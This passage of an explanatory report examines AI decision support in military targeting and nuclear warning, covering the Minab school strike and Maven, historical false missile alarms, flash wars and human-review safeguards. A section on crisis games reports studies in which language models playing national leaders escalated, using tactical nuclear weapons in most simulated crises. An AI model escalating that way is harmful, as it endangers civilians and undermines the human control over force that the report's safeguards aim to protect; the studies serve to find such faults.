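In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people for the strike. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed the school. The later reports support him on where the error began, but they also describe two contributions from AI that he plays down: the speed with which staff prepared the list and the trust some of them placed in Maven.

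| Reported cause | When it arose | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| The target database still listed a military site | From about 2016 | None |
| An analyst's note went into an unconnected tool | 2019 | None |
| Civilian-harm staff lost most of their posts | Before the war | None |
| Leaders wanted an overwhelming first day | February 2026 | Indirect, since faster tools made the order easier to carry out |
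| Staff did hours of target work in minutes | February 2026 | Direct |
| The school became a recommended first-day target | February 2026 | Direct, since staff put the false record through Maven with the others |
| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | February 2026 | None, as people overrode the software |
| Staff expected Maven to notice stale data | February 2026 | Indirect, through a mistaken belief about the tool |

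Nothing reported so far suggests that an AI system misidentified the school in Minab as a naval base. heise online, in *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, also found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in selecting the target. Discussions of Maven often cite Pentagon data, reported by Air Force Times, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. These figures are a good reason to worry about a system picking out vehicles in drone video, but they have little bearing on Minab, where the label came from a database. A more accurate image classifier would have helped there only if someone had used it to check the building.

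Palantir told Bloomberg that other people had to answer for the data in Maven and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality, but added that users often expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. Palantir may be right about the contract, but an officer who sees 150 sources of data combined on one screen could easily assume that something had compared them with each other, and neither the company nor Central Command seems to have corrected that belief in time. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that one was technically possible before.

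It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. Planners would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and someone might have looked more closely at each one. But the Guards' navy was a high priority, and the false record was at least six years older than the war, so a slower staff with the same database might have struck the school too. AI most likely contributed by making it practical to act on so many old records at once.

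### What the quality of review is worth

A simple sum shows how much can depend on the people who check the list. Suppose 2 per cent of nominated targets are wrong.

| Targets nominated | Wrong targets | Missed if reviewers catch 80% | Missed if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose 2% of the targets on a command's list are wrong. If the command doubles the list from 500 to 1,000 and hurries its reviewers so that they catch half the errors instead of four-fifths, it attacks 10 wrong targets instead of 2. The increase comes partly from the longer list and partly from weaker review. Better software could offset some of it, but even if the software halved the errors on the longer list before review, hurried reviewers would miss 5, compared with the 4 that careful reviewers would miss on the same list without the software.

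All these rates are invented. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many of the targets in Iran were wrong or how many errors reviewers caught. An error rate of 2 per cent across 13,000 targets would mean 260 errors before review.

The sum also counts review as a single step, but the American process has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If three reviewers each catch half the errors and work independently, they miss only one error in eight, or about 2.5 of the 20. But if all three read the same false record, they may well miss the same 10. According to the Free Press Journal, the staff who handled the Minab site remained highly confident that it was a Revolutionary Guard facility. Several people may have approved the site, but their approvals weren't independent checks if they all took the label from the same database.

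As in Kabul in 2021, more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for different evidence. Ten minutes spent checking a current satellite image or the business listings might have been enough.

### The inquiries and the American response

Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered an investigation in March and gave it to an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted his findings in April. The Pentagon has not published them and says the matter is still under investigation. An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, said Hegseth's advisers had told staff that they meant to hold the findings back until after the elections at the earliest. As of 22 November,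 after the elections, officials had still not stated the causes.

The secrecy may have affected later decisions, because officers choosing targets in the spring may not have learned how the worst mistake of the first day happened. The Jerusalem Post, in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, reports CNN's finding that Central Command restricted what investigators had learned to a few officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. As of early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One source said this review could not run alongside an independent investigation.

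The UN mission reported in September that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", which ruled out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base (The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). Its experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. In their view, the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and it went beyond negligence by striking while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. If accurate, CNN's account of the dismissed warnings would be important evidence for the finding of recklessness, since officers who overrode a warning that their data were old could hardly have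 been unaware of the risk.

The White House rejected the criticism. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran was responsible for war crimes in the conflict, according to ABP Live's *UN Panel Flags Possible US War Crimes In Iran Strikes*. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame for the strike, and told Fox News in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials have also repeated that the United States does not target civilians, which answers an accusation of deliberately killing children but not the mission's accusation that American forces were reckless.

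In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its investigation continued. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion, but those 30 days would not begin as long as officials describe the investigation as ongoing.

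### Warnings that reached the cockpit

In the same war, AI also saved time in a way that probably protected people. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (the American name for the campaign), reports a case that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, described to a Senate committee in May. On the first day, his staff realised that Iranian defences were endangering Reaper drones and other aircraft. Useful intelligence about the threats existed, but it was Top Secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to turn it into a form that crews could receive. A small team built AI tools that convert the information to the lower Secret level and deliver it to cockpits and drone control stations in two or three seconds. Nine people supervise the process instead of handling each message.

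A Reaper cruises at roughly 300 kilometres an hour, so it flies about 125 kilometres in 25 minutes and 250 metres in three seconds. The longer distance could easily take it into the range of a missile battery that its crew has not yet heard about.

Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. He gave no number and didn't explain how the command had decided that an aircraft would otherwise have been lost. By then, Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. Those losses show that the threat was real, but not how many other losses the tool prevented. The claim is still plausible because the delay was long, the work was mostly clerical, and crews could act on a warning at once.

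Errors also do less harm here than in targeting. If the tool passes on a false warning, a crew makes an unnecessary detour, though a mistake in lowering the classification could expose a secret source. The time available depended on the Iranian batteries, and the minutes saved gave pilots and drone operators more time to turn away, without requiring anyone to approve a strike faster.

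## Minutes of warning and the risk of escalation

Commanders can stop using a target list when they learn it is out of date, but they can't recall a nuclear missile after launch. A leader may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real before ordering a launch in response. Some people hope AI will give leaders more time to decide, while others fear that faster machines on both sides will leave no time to correct a mistake before the enemy responds to it.

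### From detection to decision

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, spent decades studying how a president would order a nuclear strike. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes the sequence of events that would follow a Russian launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat |
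| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command explains the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and confirms his identity with a code |
| 18–22 | The Pentagon sends the order and launch crews authenticate it |
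| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

This gives the president about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the time at less than ten minutes, and NTI, an American non-profit, puts it at two or three minutes at best. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner. Radar confirmation comes while the president is already deliberating, so a decision at minute 11 may rely on satellites alone.

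The flight time of the Russian missiles creates unavoidable time pressure, but the deadline at minute 17 applies only if the president wants to fire the U.S. land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them in their silos. According to CFR's *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, a president can instead "ride out" the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, though the consequences would be catastrophic if the attack is real.

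Congress asked for a study of whether presidents should have more time to decide on using nuclear weapons. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found little pressure to launch early in most circumstances, because American submarines at sea are very hard to destroy. They still recommended keeping the option to launch early, because an enemy who can't count on destroying American missiles in their silos has less reason to attack, and because a president who decides too slowly might fail to prevent further strikes. Critics reply that the option makes false alarms much more dangerous, since a president who plans to wait for explosions before launching can't start a war over a computer fault.

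### Alarms that people doubted

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation by Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed details that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers established that the alarm was false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he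 was not on board.

The following June, a faulty chip caused two more alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and soon 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes after the first false reading, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed.

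*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, gives three reasons why officers disbelieved the screens within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers on the screens did not follow a pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. Even so, the officers did not close the emergency conference until 32 minutes after the first false reading. When the fault recurred on 6 June, SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

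One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, and then a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) follows Gates in dating this to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of the call.

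In March 1980, the Soviet Union set off an alarm by firing missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Because the missiles were real, officers could not settle the alarm by checking whether the sensors had detected anything, and they needed time to follow the missiles' flight. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that they ended the conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

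### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites when a siren sounded and his screen reported an American launch. The system reported four more within minutes. Petrov told the BBC that the computer had rated the warning's reliability as "highest" (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013).

Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's images did not confirm the launches, and radar operators told him they had seen no missiles. He also doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before. The warning had passed 28 or 29 checks, which also made him suspicious because he wasn't sure that was possible. He reported a malfunction. He became certain he was right only 23 minutes later, when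 nothing had exploded. According to RFE/RL, sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

The popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors exaggerates the danger, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Petrov's judgement was good, but avoiding war did not depend on it alone. The computer had probably sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and several higher command centres would have assessed it. Soviet procedure was also to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. At most, leaders would have issued a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order later.

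Russia may now depend more on its warning system. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. But Podvig suspects the basic procedure has not changed and that the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

### What made doubt reasonable

People could reject these alarms because they had evidence from outside the faulty part of the system. American designers had combined heat-detecting satellites with radars that track objects, so that one natural event or broken part was unlikely to cause errors in both.

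Officers also knew how common false indications were. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held in the 18 months to June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and none involved an attack. But repeated false alarms can make people complacent. Brown worried that they would lead someone to ignore a real alarm, and the senators asked whether staff could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

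Petrov's argument that a surprise attack was unlikely would be much weaker in a crisis. To use invented figures, suppose a satellite system detects every attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000, while radars confirm 99 per cent of real attacks and rarely give false alarms.

| | Quiet night | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack before any alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
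| After a satellite alarm | 1% | 91% |
| If the radars then detect nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

When there is no crisis, an officer can reasonably doubt an alarm before seeing any other evidence. In a crisis the same alarm is probably real, so only radar data can justify doubt, and radars need time to detect missiles. All the false alarms described here came in peacetime. Chambers and colleagues note that officers identified every past false missile warning before the president had to decide how to respond. That record is reassuring about the procedures, but it doesn't show how they would work in a war between nuclear powers.

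### Could AI add minutes?

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to recognise a launch sooner and with fewer errors, leaving leaders more time. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect the exhaust within a minute, and the warning teams report about three minutes later. Software might save most of those three minutes, which would be a large gain for a leader who has seven. It could save less of the next five minutes, when officers are trying to reach the president and the advisers, and radar still couldn't detect a missile before it came into view.

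Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would keep even this gain, because people would have to check every alarm the system raised. If checking took four minutes and the software had saved three, the president would have one minute less to decide. The objection is strongest if the AI replaces an existing assessment. If it runs alongside the present sensors and teams, it could add another source of evidence without taking time from them.

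An AI system could also hide reasons for doubt if it merged all the data into a single confidence score. On 3 June 1980, officers could tell something was wrong because their screens disagreed. They would lose that clue if a program averaged the conflicting data or used the same flawed model to interpret both satellite and radar data. A high confidence score can also accompany a false warning, as when Petrov's computer rated the reliability of its false alarm "highest".

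AI might give leaders more extra time before a launch than after it. Software that detected crews preparing missiles could give a government hours to consult and to move its forces. But the other side's leaders could have less time to decide, because they would know that their launchers were easier to find and might disperse them or use them earlier for fear of losing them.

### Flash wars

A "flash war" is a conflict that escalates because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes it as one of several ways analysts expect AI to destabilise relations between great powers.

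The term comes from stock-market flash crashes. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order helped start a fall in American share prices. Other trading programs reacted to the fall and to each other, and within minutes the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below its opening level. It soon recovered most of the loss.

Speed could make war more dangerous by leaving no time to notice that the rules for responding to attacks are too aggressive. Suppose, as a simple model, that each side's system responds to every attack with one that is 20 per cent stronger. If a response takes ten seconds, there is time for 30 in five minutes, and the last is about 237 times as strong as the original attack. If officers must meet for half an hour before each response, nobody has responded in that time. But if every response is 20 per cent weaker than the attack before it, the exchange soon fades, however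 fast the systems are.

War differs from markets in several ways, and some of them make escalation harder to stop. A five-second pause in trading helped stop the 2010 crash, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. No exchange can pause rival armed forces, and no one can undo a missile strike. Other differences would slow a war down. Missiles take time to fly, launchers run out of ammunition, and governments have not connected their nuclear weapons to programs that fire without human approval. A flash war is more plausible among drones, air defences and cyber weapons. Its nuclear danger would be indirect, because leaders might have to interpret an ambiguous warning after machines had started a battle.

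In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert over a false alarm and put their own forces on alert, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### What crisis games show

In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that included a wargame of a conventional conflict. Human players decided how much freedom to give AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed the systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, sometimes giving up human control to make a threat more convincing. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

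Later studies had language models make the decisions themselves. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how teams drawn from 214 national security experts and simulated teams run by now-outdated OpenAI models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices agreed considerably, but the models could be more aggressive, and the results depended on the model and how the simulation was set up. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to imitate people.

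Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in 2026. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them. One model was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. No human teams played the same games, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

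Unlike a human commander, an AI model in a war game has no family in the target area and no allies to answer to. Its choices may also change with the wording of its instructions. These games are useful for finding faults in models before military staff ask them for advice, but they don't show what a president would do with that advice.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this as evidence that rivals can cooperate to reduce the risk of inadvertent war. It also mentions a broader political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Amoroso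 and colleagues think the major nuclear powers broadly agree on this principle.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system could send launch orders directly to missile silos if an attack had killed the leadership. In the 1980s, officials discussed a mode in which it would do this automatically, but Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way.

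The recent promises are political statements that other governments can't easily verify. The agreement between Biden and Xi also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead to it. AI could advise people on escalation without being connected to the launchers, a point made in an earlier RAND paper. A president could keep the promise and still have seven minutes to act on a machine's assessment that nobody had time to check.

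## Training, rules and design that could protect judgement

Commanders can't lengthen a missile's flight, but they can decide in advance who checks a machine's output, what information those people see and how many cases each of them handles. Advocates of speed worry that such measures will let targets escape, and some critics doubt that the measures would restore real control. Researchers have tested few of them on military users, so there is not yet enough evidence to settle the argument.

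| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preset limits on automatic fire | Decades of use in air defence, with accidents | Fails in cases nobody foresaw |
| Evidence for and against on the screen | Simulator trial with eight naval crews | Reading time |
| Asking for the user's view first | Experiments with civilians | Slower and unpopular |
| Showing the age of data | Warnings that commanders reportedly overrode before Minab | Many warnings about sound records |
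| Training officers to question an assessment | Simulator studies with naval officers | Training time |
| Training with faulty aids | Laboratory work with civilians | May teach too much distrust |
| Red teams and civilian-harm staff | Opinions of commanders who used them | Skilled people |
| A stated reason before each strike | Proposal only | Can become a formality |
| A cap on cases per reviewer | Proposal only, for targeting | More reviewers or fewer strikes |

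### Deciding in a calmer hour

Before entering a strait, a ship's captain might allow automatic fire only at contacts flying below 100 metres, faster than 800 kilometres an hour, and from the direction of the hostile coast. An airliner at cruising height fails the first condition, so the captain has protected it before any contact appears. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) notes that automated air defences complete engagements on their own only within narrow limits that people set in advance. He wants allied governments to agree which targeting judgements will stay human before they fully integrate AI.

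A friendly jet flying home low and fast from that coast would meet all three of the captain's conditions. Presets therefore need triggers that suspend them, such as a fault in the identification equipment or the return of a strike group. They also need an expiry time, so that someone checks whether the facts behind them have changed. CSET similarly recommends that commanders authorise the use of a DSS for a particular time, place and context, and prepare their forces to change the software's settings as circumstances change.

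Delegating routine approvals gives a commander more time for hard cases. A general with 100 minutes for 100 requests can give each one minute, but if subordinates can approve the 80 that meet written criteria, each of the other 20 gets five. However, a hard case can look routine and be delegated too. The school at Minab was on record as a naval facility, so it would probably have gone to the subordinates.

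### What the screen shows

Talbert wants doctrine to state when software must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. For the building at Minab, a display might have listed "naval facility" beside "former naval building, now civilian", with the fence and football pitch as evidence for the second. The US Navy's experimental display listed evidence for and against a threat in a similar way, and crews did better with it. But software can't offer a useful rival explanation unless it is connected to the evidence, and a token alternative might only make the first answer look well tested.

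Showing the age of data is simpler, but a warning is not enough if officers can easily dismiss it, as senior commanders reportedly did before Minab. If 400 of 1,000 records carry a warning and only 20 of those 400 are wrong, officers will find nothing wrong with 19 out of 20 flagged records and may stop checking when they are in a hurry. A stricter design would take a target off the list when its record expires and put it back only after someone has looked at a recent image. This would delay some strikes, mostly on fixed sites.

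Uncertainty is hard to convey if people use the same word for different probabilities. One officer may say "probably" when an event is 55 per cent likely, and another when it is 85 per cent likely. Under a 2022 Pentagon plan, the Joint Staff was to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the Joint Staff's work did not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed this.

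Talbert also proposes hiding the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that the number doesn't sway it. A stronger version would hide the recommendation too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs on 199 online volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

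The West Point cadets also answered before seeing any advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so their results can't show how much answering first helped. Holbrook's participants answered first too and still often deferred to the robot, so answering first probably helps only people who can look at the evidence again.

Talbert's least demanding proposal is that the officer authorising a strike should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and pause if no plain reason comes to mind. This might take 20 seconds. He acknowledges that it could become a formality, which is more likely now that the software could write the sentence.

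### Training people to expect mistakes

Instructors can make a decision aid give wrong advice now and then during training, so that trainees learn where it fails and how to check it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people running a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the risk of over-reliance.

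The instructor has to choose how often the aid fails. If the real tool is wrong once in 200 cases, a realistic exercise of 100 cases will often contain no errors. If the instructor raises the rate to one in ten, trainees get practice but may come to distrust a good tool. Telling them the real rate afterwards might help, if it is known.

Officers can also learn to doubt their own reading of events, as in the crystal-ball exercise that grew out of the Vincennes shootdown. According to a DoD Inspector General review, the Joint Special Operations Command developed its own cognitive bias training and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployment. The review doesn't report whether people made fewer mistakes after the training.

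CSET recommends going beyond one-off courses, with examinations for people who use decision support systems in lethal operations, regular certification of whole units, and an officer in each unit who records the software's flaws and users' mistakes. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models, a unit's certificate could soon refer to a model it no longer uses. Units would then have to requalify often or keep an older model whose faults they know.

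### Reviewers whose job is to object

A red team is a group that looks for other explanations and for reasons a plan might fail. Talbert would apply this to targeting by having one person find a target and another authorise the attack, which is already American practice in most cases. In small units, he would accept a short break or a second check. The Minab strike suggests that an independent reviewer needs different sources from the person who found the target, as well as a different job.

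The civilian-harm teams that Hegseth cut did some of this work. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that they sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes. In early 2025 Hegseth gave commanders three choices: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the first, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would make its lethal operations less efficient by increasing the risk of misidentified targets. It had 16 staff, said it needed at least nine, and ended up with one. (Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, repeats The Intercept's figure of ten staff before the cuts.)

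Commanders who want more strikes have little reason to defend staff who only slow them down, so their support is meaningful evidence that the teams help. But it is still opinion, and nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without the teams. American strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians in the spring of 2025, while the programme was shrinking, but that doesn't show how many of those deaths a full team would have prevented.

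Officials estimated the cost of all this work at about $80 million a year, roughly the price of 30 to 40 Tomahawk missiles. Staffing is a harder problem than funding. The DoD Inspector General reports that 14 parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring and training qualified staff even before the cuts.

A cap on cases per reviewer would protect reviewers' time. If nobody may review more than 24 targets in a 12-hour shift, each target gets half an hour on average, and a commander who wants 1,000 targets reviewed in a day must find 42 reviewers or accept fewer targets. American rules already set a similar cap for cancer screening. A technician may examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in a day, over at least eight hours, and laboratories may not treat that maximum as a performance target. Armed forces would need the same ban, and would also have to let reviewers spend five minutes on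 an easy case and two hours on a hard one.

### When a pause costs more than it saves

Advocates of speed object that every added check gives some targets time to escape. Talbert accepts that his measures strain manpower and cause delay, and that people under pressure will find ways around them. He would relax some of them for missile defence and keep them for deliberate strikes, where an error does the most damage.

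As a rough example, suppose a ten-minute check catches half of all wrong targets, and each strike on a wrong target kills 20 civilians. Suppose also that a launcher stays in place for an hour, so ten more minutes reduce the chance of hitting it by a sixth, and that it will kill six people if it escapes.

| Target | Chance it is the wrong target | Deaths the check prevents | Deaths the delay causes |
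|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed building | 2% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Launcher, clear sighting | 2% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Launcher, doubtful sighting | 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

On these invented figures, officers should check the building and the doubtful launcher, and strike the clearly identified launcher at once if legal requirements are met. Checking a fixed building takes staff time but rarely means losing the chance to strike it. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 buildings comes to about 167 hours, or a day's work for 14 officers on 12-hour shifts.

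A required pause could therefore apply to chosen categories, such as fixed sites with old records or strikes that might end peace talks. An enemy who learns the categories may hide launchers at sites they cover. Commanders can also avoid the pause by calling everything urgent. One safeguard would be to require anyone who waives a check to record what will happen if the strike waits and who set the deadline. By most accounts, Washington set the deadline at Minab.

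Brian Hudson proposes a different kind of pause in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). After grave civilian harm, the armed forces would have to stop, allow an independent audit and account for the incident publicly. Air forces sometimes ground a type of aircraft after a crash for similar reasons. Halting a whole campaign could give the enemy time to recover, but halting only the strikes that relied on the same kind of record would carry much less risk.

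### Maven after Minab

The United States responded to Minab partly by adding more software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

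A person familiar with the new tools told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. That shows they can find errors, but not what share they find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and hurried reviewers used to catch 10 of them. The software then flags 60 for close review, and the reviewers trust the rest. If the 60 include 15 of the wrong targets and reviewers catch them all, 5 errors get through instead of 10. If the 60 include only 8, at least 12 get through. In this example, the tool reduces errors only if it finds more than half of them, or if people keep checking the targets it doesn't flag.

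Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative database. An analyst may remove a school from one target list while its false label stays in that database for the next planner to use.

### What the American rules leave out

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose current version took effect in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senator Ruben Gallego summarised its other safeguards in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026): weapons must work as intended, operate within geographic limits, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before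 fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from that review, so the policy already takes into account the time available to respond.

The directive applies to weapon systems, so a decision-support system generally falls outside it, however little time its users have. It requires the designers of a Patriot battery to give operators an understandable display with clear feedback on the system's status, but does not require the same of those who design a targeting list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring testing and senior review to tools like Maven, but officials would have to decide where the kill chain begins, or they might have to review every database and spreadsheet that feeds it.

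The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It calls for faster adoption of AI, and also for reliable, controllable systems, rigorous testing, and training in what AI can and can't do. It sets no minimum for the time or information a person must have before approving a target.

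A week later, Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth of the danger of a rapid revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. But a source told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change, and the retired general Jack Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest revisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends clearer definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline passed on 3 September. No new text had drawn public attention by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly.

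Civilian-harm rules cover strikes that staff plan with a DSS, but people have to carry them out. The DoD Inspector General's review, dated 13 May 2026, examined the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025 officials had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. They had fully met none by the deadline that September, although the Joint Staff maintained that one was complete. Slow hiring and weak oversight had delayed the work before Hegseth took office. After he took office, the Army stopped funding a shared database of incidents and red-team instructors, although he had announced no formal decision on the programme.

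The inspector general's review concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating policy and law, which is stronger than the review's wording. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for compliance. Yet Defense One reports that he had proposed in April to revive the programme with 70 full-time staff, about a third of its former size.

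### The talks in Geneva

International texts on automation bias are weaker still. Sixty countries have endorsed a non-binding political declaration, made outside the UN, that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias.

In early September 2026, diplomats at UN talks in Geneva worked on a draft agreement about lethal autonomous weapons. The draft required a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike, which would have come close to covering decision support as well. According to a Washington Post report summarised by the Ukrainian site Glavcom, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day getting that clause and several others removed, including requirements that AI systems behave predictably and reliably. The account comes from three unnamed people who knew about the closed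 sessions. The talks can only make recommendations, and delegations planned to meet again in November to decide whether to pursue a treaty.
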